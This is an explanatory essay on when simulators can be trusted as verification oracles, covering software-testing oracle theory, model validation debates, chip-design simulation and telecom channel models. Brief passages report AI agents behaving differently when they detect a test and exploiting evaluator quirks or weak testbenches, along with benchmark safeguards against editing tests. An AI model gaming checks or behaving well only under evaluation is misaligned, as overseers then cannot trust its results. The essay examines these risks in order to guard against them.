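# When a Simulator Can Be Trusted as a Verification Oracle

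## What a simulator's verdict is and how it can be wrong

A simulator is a program or artificial setting that stands in for a real system and computes or enacts how that system would respond. Engineers use simulators when the real system is slow, expensive or dangerous to test, or does not exist yet. Chip designers simulate a circuit before a factory makes it. AI developers test agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, in artificial homes and computer networks before releasing them. In some fields the simulator's output is one piece of evidence among several, but in others people take it as settling whether the tested thing passed. A simulator used in this second way serves as a verification oracle.

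In a simulated house run by an AI agent, a simulated resident asks for a lamp to be turned off. The agent sends the command. A tenth of a second later, the test program looks up the lamp's state, finds "off" and records a pass. At the least, the pass shows that the agent picked the right command and sent it to the right device. A stronger reading is that real home-automation software would also list the lamp as off at that moment. A still stronger one is that a real room would be dark at that moment. Whether the room would be dark a few seconds later, once everything had settled, is a separate claim. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, because a bulb takes time to fade and the software may record the change before the light goes out. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) pointed a camera at real lamps and found some still lit at moments for which a simulator had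 returned a pass.

A verdict is an answer about one property, at one moment, under one set of conditions. The test can return a pass or a fail, or it can abstain if there is too little evidence.

### The oracle problem

It is easy to run a program on thousands of inputs, but it can be very hard to know whether each output is right. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* dealt with programs for which no oracle exists, or for which the correct output is too hard to work out in practice. Many scientific programs are like this, since people often write them to find an answer they don't have. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed ways around the problem. Testers can check outputs against a formal specification or an earlier version of the program, or just watch for crashes. When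 these methods are not enough, a person has to act as the oracle and judge the output.

Barr and colleagues define a test oracle D as a function that takes a record of a test (what the tester did to the system and what the tester then observed) and returns true or false. The function is partial, meaning that for some records it returns nothing. They set beside it an ideal oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer and which nobody possesses except in trivial cases. Two properties follow:

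- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that whatever D accepts really is acceptable.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that D accepts everything that really is acceptable.

A false clearance occurs when a property passes in simulation but fails in reality, and it breaks soundness. The reverse error, a false alarm, breaks completeness. An oracle generally cannot be both sound and complete, so *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* defines an oracle more loosely, as a tool that helps a tester decide whether the program passed.

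Because testers cannot obtain G, they substitute something else, such as a camera, a laboratory measurement or a more exact calculation. In practice, "ground truth" means the reference they compare other answers against, and the quality of that reference has to be assessed separately.

### Code verification, validation and intended use

A simulator can be wrong because it solves its equations incorrectly or because it uses the wrong equations. Code verification checks that the simulator correctly solves the equations or rules its developers chose. Validation compares the simulator's output with the real system for a stated use. In *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003) quote the engineer Patrick Roache as saying that verification deals with mathematics and validation with physics.

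In code verification, the analyst runs the program on a simplified problem with a known exact solution and measures the difference, without using real-world data. The difference may come from a grid that is too coarse, time steps that are too long, a calculation that stopped before it converged, rounding, or a programming mistake. Validation compares the program's results with experiments, and Oberkampf and colleagues want error estimates for both. They treat measurement as the most faithful reflection of reality available, but do not assume that it is more accurate than the computation. They also want code verification to come first, because the errors from a programming mistake and a mistaken assumption can cancel. The program then reproduces the data and looks validated until someone fixes the programming mistake.

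Few teams can run proper validation experiments on an entire aircraft or power plant, so validation usually proceeds in tiers, from simple unit problems through benchmark cases and subsystems to the complete system where possible. How much success on one tier implies about the next depends on the physics. The inference can be strong for smooth flow of a simple fluid, but it is often weak for turbulent flow with chemical reactions.

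Chip engineers use "verification" to mean checking a design against its specification, often by running it on a simulator. In code verification, the simulator itself is under test. Both uses are correct, but a circuit can pass every check in a chip company's verification plan on a simulator that contains a bug. Oberkampf and colleagues expect the confusion between disciplines to last.

Intended use is probably the most useful idea in this literature. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, holds that a model is valid only for a particular purpose. People who use a model to answer several questions have to establish its validity for each one, and it may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another. The simulated lamp might predict very well whether a real lamp will be off within ten seconds, but poorly whether it will be off within a tenth of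 a second. Sargent asks the model's builders to specify the accuracy they need before they start, or very soon after. He also points out that too large an error under any one set of conditions makes the model invalid, whereas success under many sets does not guarantee success under the rest.

A simulator therefore needs an operating envelope, a declared range of conditions within which its verdicts are supposed to hold. Oberkampf and colleagues compare the region where experiments have tested a model with the region where engineers want to apply it, and the two often overlap only partly. They recommend running some experiments where the model is expected to fail, to find the envelope's edge. They also argue that knowing a model is doubtful for one job is about as useful to a project as knowing it is acceptable for another.

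Very often the team that built the model decides whether it is valid. Sargent prefers to give that decision to the model's users, or to an independent third party when the stakes are high or the public has to accept the result.

### The case against validation

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. Their examples were models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which had become politically important because scientists were using them to assess a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

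Oreskes and colleagues argue that a statement can be proved true only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where the meaning of every symbol is fixed and nothing outside can interfere. Suppose a writer promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, and a visitor finds the writer out because of a death in the family. The promise looks false, but it was only incomplete. If the visitor instead finds the writer at home revising and concludes that it must be raining, the visitor commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. According to Oreskes and colleagues, a modeller commits the same fallacy by declaring a model true because its output matched the data.

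Models of natural systems are open, because they depend on incomplete data and uncertain assumptions. A groundwater model depends on how easily water moves through the rock at every point, which no one knows. Hydrologists typically measure on a small scale and then need values for blocks metres or kilometres across. The measurements themselves rest on further assumptions. So when the model's output disagrees with observation, the fault may lie in the main hypothesis or in any of the supporting ones. Agreement is also inconclusive, because a different model might have agreed equally well, or two errors may have cancelled unnoticed. Modellers can therefore confirm a model by degrees but never completely. Even a model that matches past data well may not match later data. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared such models' forecasts with later events, and none of the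 models had predicted accurately.

Engineers concede most of this. Oberkampf and colleagues agree that experiments can only disprove a physical model, and that nobody can prove a complex code free of errors. They write that "we do not require 'absolute truth'", and ask only for a statistically meaningful comparison between computation and measurement. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) counts Oreskes and colleagues among those who think validation impossible, and defines a validated model modestly, as one that meets stated performance requirements for a stated use in a stated context. The model need not be true, or even the best available, and it has to be validated again if the context changes. On this view a model can fail as a scientific theory and still pass as a forecasting tool. For a limited use, the model's error only has to stay within the limits that use requires. A homeowner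 who wants the lamp off within ten seconds, 999 times in 1,000, needs evidence about that figure but doesn't need to understand the electronics.

Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated this reply. The hydrologist C. F. Tsang had already proposed validating models for a particular process, site or range of application. Oreskes and colleagues answered that more than one model still fits the data even within those limits, and that people may loosen a performance target if a model cannot predict a quantity accurately enough to meet it. This raises the question of who decides what is acceptable. Calling a model adequate for complying with a regulation also leaves open whether the regulation is adequate.

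The engineers seem to be right about lamps, but their case is much weaker for waste repositories. A tester can switch a lamp a thousand times in conditions close to daily use and count the errors, and the count limits the likely error rate whatever is wrong inside the simulator. Nobody can run such a test on rock over the life of nuclear waste, so the case there rests on extrapolation, and models that agree on all the existing data can disagree about the future. The complaint about movable targets applies to both. Sargent's rule of setting the accuracy in advance is the obvious defence, but people do not reliably follow it. Rykiel names failure to state the criteria as the most common problem with ecological and environmental models.

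### Verdict fidelity and false clearance risk

If the use is bounded, testers can measure how often the simulator's verdict survives contact with reality. Zhan and colleagues define two quantities for this. Draw a scenario at random from a declared range of scenarios, choose a property, and compare the verdict in the simulator with the verdict on the real system:

Verdict fidelity = Pr(simulator verdict = real verdict)

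False clearance risk = Pr(real fail | simulated pass)

The bar in the second line means "given". The calculation includes only cases with a definite pass or fail on both sides. Zhan and colleagues count abstentions separately so that missing evidence is not counted as agreement.

The two numbers can leave very different impressions of one simulator. Here is an invented set of 1,000 cases:

| | Real pass | Real fail | Total |
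|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pass | 945 | 25 | 970 |
| Simulated fail | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The verdicts agree in 945 + 25 = 970 cases, so verdict fidelity is 97%, but a simulator that passed everything would score 95%. The false clearance risk is 25/970, or about 2.6%. Without a simulator the risk of failure was 5%, so a pass roughly halves it, but the simulator still passed half of the real failures. This hardly matters for a bedside lamp. If the property is that a space heater is off in an empty house, the 945 correct passes do not make up for the 25 false clearances.

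The result also depends on how many of the tested things were going to fail anyway. Write p for that base rate, m for the share of real failures that the simulator passes (one half here) and a for the share of real successes that it fails (5 in 950). Then

False clearance risk = mp / [mp + (1 − a)(1 − p)]

Holding m and a fixed and changing only p gives this:

| Cases that really fail | Verdict fidelity | False clearance risk |
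|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.2% | 0.25% |
| 5% | 97.0% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 79.7% | 25% |

The simulator is the same in every row, but the rate of false clearance varies a hundredfold. Someone who measures it only on easy scenarios will therefore underestimate it for harder ones. The bottom row applies to a developer who tries hundreds of weak designs and keeps whichever ones pass, regardless of the simulator's advertised accuracy. The actual rate may well be higher than the formula predicts, because m need not stay fixed. The simulator may be least accurate in the scenarios where designs fail most often.

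Zhan and colleagues warn about two other easy ways to get near-perfect agreement: using a simulator that hardly ever returns a pass, and dropping the trials in which the real outcome was hard to observe. Publishing the counts along with the rates exposes both. The counts also show how strong the evidence is. By the exact interval that Zhan and colleagues use, thirty simulated passes with no real failure among them are compatible at 95% confidence with a false clearance risk of nearly 12%. Getting that upper limit down to one in a thousand takes about 3,700 passes without a failure, and the trials have to be independent, which repeated trials in one house are not. The rates also have to be measured again if the range of scenarios, the moment of checking or the instrument changes.

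False clearance risk differs from Sargent's "model user's risk", which is the probability of accepting an invalid simulator. False clearance risk concerns a single design or agent that a simulator has passed, and it can be well above zero even when the simulator was rightly accepted.

### Equations, data and real software

The reasons for trusting a simulator depend on how it produces its answers. Some simulators, such as those for fluid flow and groundwater, solve known equations. Code verification is most useful for these because their output can be compared with exact solutions. When the output is wrong, an engineer can check the assumptions one at a time. The equations also give some reason to expect sensible behaviour slightly outside the tested conditions, though that reason weakens as the physics gets more complicated.

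Other simulators learn from data. Examples include world models, which are neural networks trained to predict what will happen after a given action, and language models that write the replies of an imaginary customer. Engineers can check that the training code works, but they have no independent set of equations that the finished network is supposed to solve. They have to judge its accuracy almost entirely by comparing its output with real cases left out of its training data. Outside the range of those cases, they have little evidence of whether it is accurate.

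The remaining kind, a sandbox, runs real software in an isolated environment where an agent's actions don't affect outside systems. If the agent deletes a file, a real operating system deletes it, so the result doesn't depend on an accurate model of file deletion. The surroundings can still be unrealistic, because users and network traffic are missing, the data is invented, and a real company would have set the permissions differently. Setups that mix real and simulated parts are common. In one of their setups, Zhan and colleagues ran the home-automation software of a live house with virtual devices in place of real ones.

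### Four sources of error

When something passes in simulation but fails in reality, the mismatch alone does not identify the cause. Four possible sources are worth distinguishing because each needs a different fix.

The simplest way a simulator's verdict can be wrong is that its model is wrong. For example, a simulated lamp might go dark the instant the command arrives, while a real lamp fades. Bugs also count as model errors, because they make the program run a different model from the one its developers intended.

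Inputs can also be wrong when the model is sound. A programmer may have the right equation for how a lamp fades but the wrong fading time, or may test only when the home network has no other traffic. Sargent thinks that attempts at validation often fail because data are bad or missing. He also thinks people can do little to establish that data are correct beyond collecting them carefully, checking them against known relationships and examining outliers.

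The grader, the part of the test that turns a record of events into a pass or a fail, can also be wrong. A grader that checks the software's list of devices will miss a bulb that didn't respond to the command, however good the rest of the simulation is. Graders in real-world tests can fail too. A camera in a sunlit room may not be able to distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one, so Zhan and colleagues counted a camera's evidence only after checking that it could.

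Finally, the subject may react to being tested. Groundwater and lamps behave the same way whether or not anyone is modelling them, but an AI agent may pick up signs that the house is artificial and behave better there than elsewhere. Researchers call this tendency evaluation awareness. Even if the simulator models every lamp correctly, with accurate inputs and a sound grader, a pass could then show only how the agent behaves when it detects a test.

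## How chip design came to rely on simulators

A chip company has to approve its design before a working copy exists. It then releases the final layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory prints the circuit layer by layer through masks, plates that each carry one layer's pattern, and an advanced chip needs dozens of them. If engineers find a mistake in the finished chip that software can't work around, the company usually needs a respin, an extra round of manufacturing that requires buying new masks and waiting months for new wafers. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) states that a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, and that estimates often put checking the design at over half of a project's spending.

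Early designers could test a circuit by wiring up separate transistors on a board and measuring the result. This stopped working as circuits moved onto single pieces of silicon. The board's long wires and separate parts behaved too differently from the chip, and circuits soon had thousands of transistors. Designers turned to simulation because it was the only affordable substitute.

### One adder from code to sign-off

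An adder in a small processor receives two 32-bit numbers and should return their sum. Its designer uses a hardware description language such as Verilog to specify what each register (a small store of bits) should hold after each clock tick. A logic simulator executes this description, and a test program called a testbench feeds in 5 and 7 and checks that the result is 12.

For a whole processor, the expected answers usually come from a reference model, a separate, simpler program that computes what each instruction should do. Krishna and colleagues had an AI agent design a processor and gave the agent Spike, a simulator of the RISC-V instruction set, as its reference model. In one test, the processor's third write to a register did not match Spike's record. The agent traced the fault to instructions that the processor should have discarded after a jump but had executed.

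A synthesis program turns the text into logic gates, chosen from a library of ready-made cells, and a separate check confirms that the gates compute the same function as the text. Layout software then places the cells and draws the wires. These wires have unwanted resistance and capacitance, which slow the signals. Parasitic extraction estimates both from the layout.

The circuit simulator SPICE can compute a circuit's voltages from moment to moment, but it is far too slow to run on a whole processor, so engineers mostly run it on one library cell at a time. *Siemens Upgrades Its AI Agent to Enable Self-Verifying Agentic AI EDA Workflows* (Hertz, 2026) describes how they repeat the run for each combination of input speed and output load, under each set of manufacturing and operating conditions. A library of 1,000 cells, with four input-to-output routes per cell, a 7-by-7 grid of speeds and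 loads, and 20 sets of conditions, would need nearly four million runs. Engineers store the resulting delays in tables.

Static timing analysis combines those tables with the extracted wires and adds up the delay along every path from one register to the next. It needs no input values, so unlike logic simulation, it doesn't depend on the choice of tests. The last stage is sign-off, a set of checks that the layout must pass before tape-out. They cover timing under all the required conditions, the drop in supply voltage across the chip, the factory's printing rules, and the match between the layout and the intended circuit. If the adder passes, the company commits the money before there is a physical adder to measure.

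### Why engineers believe SPICE

Researchers at Berkeley released SPICE in the early 1970s. It applies a law that nobody disputes, that the currents flowing into any point of a circuit must sum to zero. For a wire with capacitance C that a transistor is discharging, this gives

C × dV/dt = −I(V)

where V is the wire's voltage and I is the current through the transistor. SPICE cuts time into small steps. At each step it guesses the voltages, works out the currents, and corrects the guess until the currents balance. Suppose the capacitance is 10 femtofarads, the transistor passes a steady 100 microamps, and the next gate responds once the voltage has fallen by 0.4 volts. The delay is then 10 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 0.4 / 10⁻⁴ seconds, or 40 picoseconds (ps, trillionths of a second). If extraction finds another 3 femtofarads of wire, the delay rises to 52 ps. Real transistors don't pass a steady current,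 which is why engineers need a computer for the sum.

Code verification is easy, since anyone can compare SPICE's output with the exact solution for a circuit with a resistor and a capacitor. The main uncertainty is in I(V), the current that a transistor passes at given voltages. SPICE calculates this current from a transistor model, a set of equations whose form comes from physics and whose many parameters come from measurement. The chip factory, or foundry, makes test chips with transistors of many widths and lengths, measures their currents over a range of voltages and temperatures, and adjusts the parameters until the equations fit. SPICE is therefore partly a curve fitted to data, and its operating envelope is roughly the range that the foundry measured. To design control chips for quantum computers that work near absolute zero, engineers had to measure and model transistors again at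 those temperatures.

No two manufactured transistors are identical. Some variation affects a whole wafer, and foundries describe it with process corners, which are versions of the transistor model set to about the slowest or fastest transistors the factory will ship. Designers simulate these corners at high and low temperatures and supply voltages. Other variation is random from one transistor to the next. To account for it, designers use Monte Carlo simulation, running SPICE on the same circuit perhaps a thousand times and drawing the transistors' parameters each time from distributions the foundry measured. A thousand runs without a failure only show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. That bound is too loose for a memory cell that the chip repeats a million times, so memory designers use sampling methods that concentrate on the rare bad combinations.

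The last step is to compare the simulation with finished silicon. A common test structure is the ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of inverting gates, which never settles and keeps switching. With 101 gates and a simulated delay of 10 ps each, it should oscillate at 1/(2 × 101 × 10 ps), or 495 MHz. If the fabricated oscillator runs at 480 MHz, the real gates are about 3% slower than simulated, and the foundry can refit the model or tell designers to allow for the difference. Foundries also put these test structures on production wafers, so the comparison continues for as long as the process runs.

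This is validation for an intended use, under nearly ideal conditions. The foundry makes the same few kinds of transistor billions of times, can measure them cheaply, and learns within months whether the simulator was right. A groundwater modeller has none of these advantages. But even when the simulator is sound, bad data can cause errors in later steps. Hertz points out that timing tools assume the delay tables are correct, so one wrong entry can lead them to approve a chip that will miss its timing requirements.

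### A timing check with room for model error

Suppose the processor runs at 1 GHz, which leaves 1,000 ps between clock ticks. At the slow corner, the first register takes 60 ps to release its number and the adder's gates and wires take 780 ps. The receiving register needs the sum 40 ps before the tick, which might arrive 30 ps early. The total is 910 ps, which leaves 90 ps of spare time that engineers call slack.

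The 840 ps for the register and adder is a model's prediction. Suppose that on earlier chips made with this process, paths ran on average 2% slower than predicted, with a standard deviation of 2%. A cautious team might add a margin equal to the average slowdown plus three standard deviations, which is 8%, or 67 ps. These figures are invented to illustrate an ordinary method.

| | 1 GHz | 1.05 GHz |
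|---|---|---|
| Time between ticks | 1,000 ps | 952 ps |
| Predicted time needed | 910 ps | 910 ps |
| Slack without a margin | 90 ps | 42 ps |
| Margin for model error | 67 ps | 67 ps |
| Slack with the margin | 23 ps | −25 ps |

At 1.05 GHz the adder passes without the margin and fails with it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this path has about a 6% chance of being too slow in silicon. The team could accept that for one path, but a chip may have thousands. If their errors were independent, 1,000 paths that just met the full margin would still have about a 74% chance of including a failure. The real chance is lower because many of the errors are shared, since a slow wafer slows everything on it.

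If a sum arrives late, the company can still sell the chip at a lower speed. But slowing the clock doesn't help if a signal arrives so early that it overwrites a value the next register is still reading. Designers therefore also check for early signals, especially at the fast corner, and keep a separate margin for them.

### Exact answers to too few questions

Logic simulation has almost no error of this kind. The adder's description either produces 12 from 5 and 7 or it doesn't, and the simulator executes that description almost exactly. But two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ combinations, and a simulator that tried a billion every second would need about 585 years to run them all. Engineers therefore have to choose which combinations to run. They also have to specify the correct answers.

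The "almost" allows for some exceptions. Verilog has a value X, for "unknown", which no real wire can hold. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Ashish Darbari of the verification company Axiomise warns that synthesis tools may treat an X as a free choice between 0 and 1, exposing parts of a design that users were never meant to reach. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of language models as reviewers of hardware code, audited 120 designs and found six whose testbench failures came from quirks of simulated time rather than faulty logic. One design failed because the open-source simulator Icarus skipped an update at time zero, and all twelve models had judged that design correct. The six designs accounted for half of the penalties that models had received for accepting a bad design.

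The best-known functional failure is the division bug in Intel's Pentium processor. The Pentium calculated quotients two bits at a time and looked up each new digit in a table built into the chip. Five entries in the table held 0 instead of 2. By Intel's account, a script that copied the table into the hardware had left them out. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed errors in a long calculation with prime numbers and eventually traced them to the processor. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give 1.33382, but the chip returned 1.33374. Intel at first played down the problem, but in December it offered to replace the chips, and it took a charge of $475 million.

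Intel estimated that one in nine billion random divisions would hit the flaw. Testers choosing numbers at random would have needed about 27 billion divisions for a 95% chance of seeing it, far too many for the logic simulators of the time. If they had tried one of the bad pairs, though, a faithful simulation of the hardware would have returned the same wrong quotient as the chip, and a comparison with the right answer would have exposed the error. The problem was that the tests had missed five cells of a table, not that there was a sim-to-real gap in the ordinary sense. After 1994 Intel put much more work into formal verification, in which software proves a property for every possible input. Engineers using this method don't have to choose which inputs to test, but they still have to state the right property.

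Faster simulation lets designers test a processor on far more instructions, but even trillions of instructions from ordinary programs can fail to trigger a rare combination of events. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) ran a suite of benchmark programs, totaling more than 30 trillion instructions, on a simulated processor. Ordinary logic simulation of such a processor runs thousands of instructions per second. At one thousand per second, the suite would take about 950 years. They used reconfigurable chips that imitate the design at millions of instructions per second. At that speed the suite takes about a year of machine time, which can be split across several machines.

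### How often the first chip works

Siemens, which sells chip-design software, has commissioned surveys of verification engineers from the Wilson Research Group since 2007. One question is whether a project achieved first-silicon success, meaning that it needed no respin before production. Siemens' *Part 12*, a post on the 2022 edition, gives a success rate of about 30% historically and 24% in 2022. The *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), from Siemens' training site Verification Academy, gives 14% for 2024. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) gives 5%, down from 14.4%.

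The figures up to 2022 are not directly comparable with those from 2024 onward. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the researchers recruited from industry lists until 2022 and through a sample provider from 2024. (The 2024 report says its sample came from industry lists, and it is not clear how the two accounts fit together.) The 2024 and 2026 figures are easier to compare. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) counts 320 participants working on chips of the relevant kind, so 5% is about 16 projects. Sampling error alone would allow anything from 3% to 8%, which is still well below 14%. However, the 2026 sample includes many people working on processors and AI accelerators, so the average chip in it may be harder to get right.

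A success rate of 5% is a rate per chip, and a chip passes thousands of separate checks, so the rate can be low even when each check is reliable. If 10,000 independent checks each had a one in 10,000 risk of a false clearance, 63% of chips would have at least one. The change since 2024 also looks smaller when measured in flaws per chip. If flaws serious enough to force a respin occur independently, a success rate of 14.4% corresponds to an average of 1.9 such flaws per chip, and 5% corresponds to 3.0.

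The types and causes of the flaws are more useful evidence. Logic and functional flaws have long been the most common type. In 2022 Siemens attributed them mainly to design errors, and changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications were also a common complaint. These flaws mostly point to problems in the specification and the tests rather than in the simulator. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another maker of design software, similarly told Semiconductor Engineering that the respin figures in the 2024 survey were largely due to misunderstood specifications. He added that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. Planned respins are little evidence that a simulator failed unexpectedly.

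In an earlier edition of its survey, Siemens found that functional and clocking flaws had become less common since 2012. It blamed the falling success rate on slow or fast timing paths, drops in supply voltage, and circuits that mix analog and digital parts. Physical simulation is supposed to catch all of these problems. *Analog surges as cause of IC respins* (Dempsey, 2020) reports that the 2020 survey linked 41% of respin cases to the tuning of analog circuits, almost twice the 2018 share. Siemens found the problem again in 2022, in both old and new process generations. An analog circuit depends on exact voltages, so an error of a few percent that a digital timing margin would absorb can ruin it. *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* (Clarke) notes a rise in yield, reliability, safety and security flaws in the 2024 survey.

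Even a timing failure doesn't prove that a simulator was wrong. The team may have skipped a timing corner or tested the chip with unrealistic software. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that fail even though every block is correct, the planned tests are complete and the software boots. They fail because of interactions between parts that separate teams had checked but nobody had simulated together. Siemens says the 2026 study doesn't identify a cause of the decline.

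Low first-silicon success therefore seems to be mostly evidence of problems with specifications and test coverage, while analog circuits provide the clearest evidence of problems with the physical models. The surveys can't settle this because they only publish categories of flaw. Settling it would require knowing, for each respin, whether engineers had simulated the failing property under the conditions in which it failed and got a pass.

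### AI agents that design against the tools

In 2026 AI agents began to design whole processors, using these simulators and timing tools to judge whether each attempt was good enough. Krishna and colleagues at Verkor, which built the agent Design Conductor, report that it turned a 219-word list of requirements into a finished processor layout in 12 hours, without human help, and met timing at 1.48 GHz. The agent sometimes reasoned badly about hardware. At one point it assumed that fewer lines of dependent code would mean a faster circuit, and it used the timing reports to correct such mistakes. But the timing figures can't be correlated with finished silicon, because they are based on ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes a later version that designed an accelerator for AI models and mapped it onto a reconfigurable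 chip.

Cui and colleagues, at Berkeley, set agents to improve an existing open-source processor. In under a month, the agents raised the work done per clock cycle by 85% and the clock speed by 27%. Together these changes made the benchmark programs run 2.34 times as fast, but the processor's area grew by a third. Cui and colleagues warn that agents exploit quirks in an evaluator if the set-up lets them, so they ran the evaluation in a sandbox that the agents could neither read nor change. They scored each attempt on 128 short excerpts from the benchmark programs, then used the full programs for the final run. An agent therefore could not have succeeded by tuning the processor to the excerpts alone, though it could still have tuned the processor to those programs. The clock speed comes from synthesis rather than a manufactured chip.

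Siemens makes the strongest claims. In *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust*, it writes that its physics-based engines "define the ground truth" for every decision its agent makes. In its example, an engineer asks the agent to generate a library's delay tables, check them and fix any problems, then leaves it to run overnight. Siemens says this makes the work more than ten times faster. A check against SPICE should catch a delay that the agent made up, but it won't catch an error in the transistor model or the omission of a corner that nobody requested. Later tools use these tables without checking them.

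Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the 2026 survey's participants use AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% have integrated it broadly. Part of that use is writing tests. In *UCAgent*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that tests a block of a chip in 31 stages, each with its own automatic check. The agent executed up to 98.5% of the code in the blocks it tested and found previously unreported defects. But this coverage only measures which lines ran, and a testbench can run a faulty line without detecting the wrong result.

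In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) measured how often that happens by planting small faults in correct designs, such as a reversed comparison or a missing reset, and counting how many each testbench caught. The testbenches came from RTLLM, a public set of design tasks that researchers use to grade language models. Of the 46 he could audit, 72% missed more than 5% of the faults. Three caught none, and two of those passed a design whose main output was inverted. *NotSoTiny* (2025) found a similar weakness in a set of existing testbenches, which passed 95–97% of the generated code that was valid Verilog.

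Bhadra first reported that all 60 of his own testbenches caught at least 95% of the planted faults. He then found that he had excluded 72 faults, many because he thought no test could detect them. When he ran his existing tests on these 72, they caught 36. An outside review found that he was also counting faults caught by a different kind of check. After the corrections, 46 of the 60 testbenches met the 95% threshold.

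In *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA let an agent revise its designs until they passed, and reached 100% on several benchmarks, including RTLLM. A 100% score on RTLLM means that every design satisfied its testbench, but Bhadra's audit shows that many of those testbenches would also have accepted broken designs. Repeated attempts against the same test make this problem worse. Yu and colleagues do not claim to have solved hardware design, and they name verification quality as one of the main remaining bottlenecks. It is unknown how many of the passing designs are faulty, and the faults in Bhadra's audit were generated by a program, not by an agent trying to pass the tests.

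*CLOSER-Bench* (2026) tries to block the obvious ways for an agent to cheat. Its final evaluator rebuilds each design with clean copies of the scripts, locks the testbenches and reference models, and varies the inputs and corners from those the agent practised on. It also checks that optimised gates still compute the original function, and looks for paths that the agent has exempted from timing analysis. Locking the files stops an agent from editing the tests but doesn't help with faults that the hidden tests also miss, so someone still has to plant faults and count how many go undetected.

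## How telecom uses shared channel models

Telecom companies compare proposals for a new standard by simulating radio links with a shared channel model, which is a statistical description of the places where people use phones. They have to agree on the standard with their competitors, often before anyone has built the equipment. They also can't measure the link between a phone and a base station the way a foundry measures the transistors its customers simulate, because the link differs on every street and changes whenever the user turns around.

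### From a transmitted block to an error rate

A radio channel is everything that happens to a signal between the transmitting antenna and the receiving one. The signal weakens with distance. Buildings block it and reflect it, so several copies arrive with different delays (a copy that travels 300 metres further arrives a microsecond later). If the phone is moving, the frequency of each copy also shifts slightly, which is the Doppler effect. A common simplified form is

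y(t) = c₁(t) × x(t − τ₁) + c₂(t) × x(t − τ₂) + … + noise

where x is the transmitted signal, y is the received signal and each τ is a delay. Each c is a complex number that gives the strength and phase of a group of copies arriving at nearly the same time. The copies in a group can reinforce or cancel each other, so moving a phone by a few centimetres can make the signal much weaker.

Phones and base stations send data in blocks, with extra bits that let the receiver correct some errors. The block error rate is the share of blocks that the receiver still fails to decode. Networks often aim for about 10% on the first attempt, since they can resend failed blocks.

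A link-level simulation follows one transmitter and one receiver. The program encodes blocks of random bits, draws a random channel and random noise, runs the receiver's algorithm and counts the blocks that fail. This is Monte Carlo simulation, which chip designers also use for transistor variation. Measuring a block error rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 simulated blocks. A system-level simulation covers a whole network, typically 19 sites with three sectors each, and includes interference between cells. Decoding every block there would take too long, so the program usually looks up the block error rate on a curve from earlier link-level runs.

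### Random streets from measured statistics

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), where operators and manufacturers write the mobile standards, publishes the shared channel model as a technical report, TR 38.901. It covers frequencies from 0.5 to 100 GHz in city streets with low base stations ("urban micro"), cities with rooftop base stations ("urban macro"), countryside, offices and factories.

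These models use random draws instead of a map. The simulator scatters users around a base station and draws at random whether each has a clear line of sight, with a probability that generally falls with distance. It calculates the average signal loss from a formula and adds a random amount for obstacles. Then it draws how widely the copies of the signal spread in delay and direction, and generates clusters of rays to match. Engineers fitted the formulas and distributions to measurements taken in real places.

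*On Channel Model to Bridge the Gap between MIMO Design and Performance* (Berrah, Visoz and colleagues, 2026) describes two simpler 3GPP versions of the full model. The clustered delay line (CDL) fixes the delays, powers and directions of the clusters at typical values. The tapped delay line (TDL) keeps delays and powers but does not model individual directions. The 3GPP group that designs new radio techniques uses the full model and the CDL. The group that sets minimum performance for phones has used the TDL because it takes few resources to run on test equipment.

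### What calibration checks

Each company writes its own simulator from the text of TR 38.901, so a programming mistake in one simulator could give two companies different results for the same algorithm. 3GPP therefore specifies calibration scenarios, which fix the layout, frequency, antenna heights, transmit power and placement of users. The companies run these scenarios and submit the distributions of the signal loss between users and their base stations, the ratio of signal to interference, and the spreads in delay and direction. Then they compare the curves. If one company's curve for signal loss is 3 dB away from all the others (a factor of two in power), its engineers may have got the antenna gain wrong.

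The companies verify their code by checking independent programs against each other, because a random city has no exact solution. *Agentic AI for Wireless Research* (Cammerer, 2026), a set of slides from NVIDIA, describes a coding agent that turned TR 38.901 into a calibrated simulator in 48 hours for about $1,500. The agent struggled with nested tables, the layout of 57 sectors, and calibration metrics that 3GPP had described only in prose.

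Calibration cannot reveal a mistake in TR 38.901 itself. Suppose one of its formulas gave a loss 5 dB too low. Every company that implemented the formula correctly would get the same wrong curve, and the calibration would succeed. Finding the mistake would take measurements on real streets.

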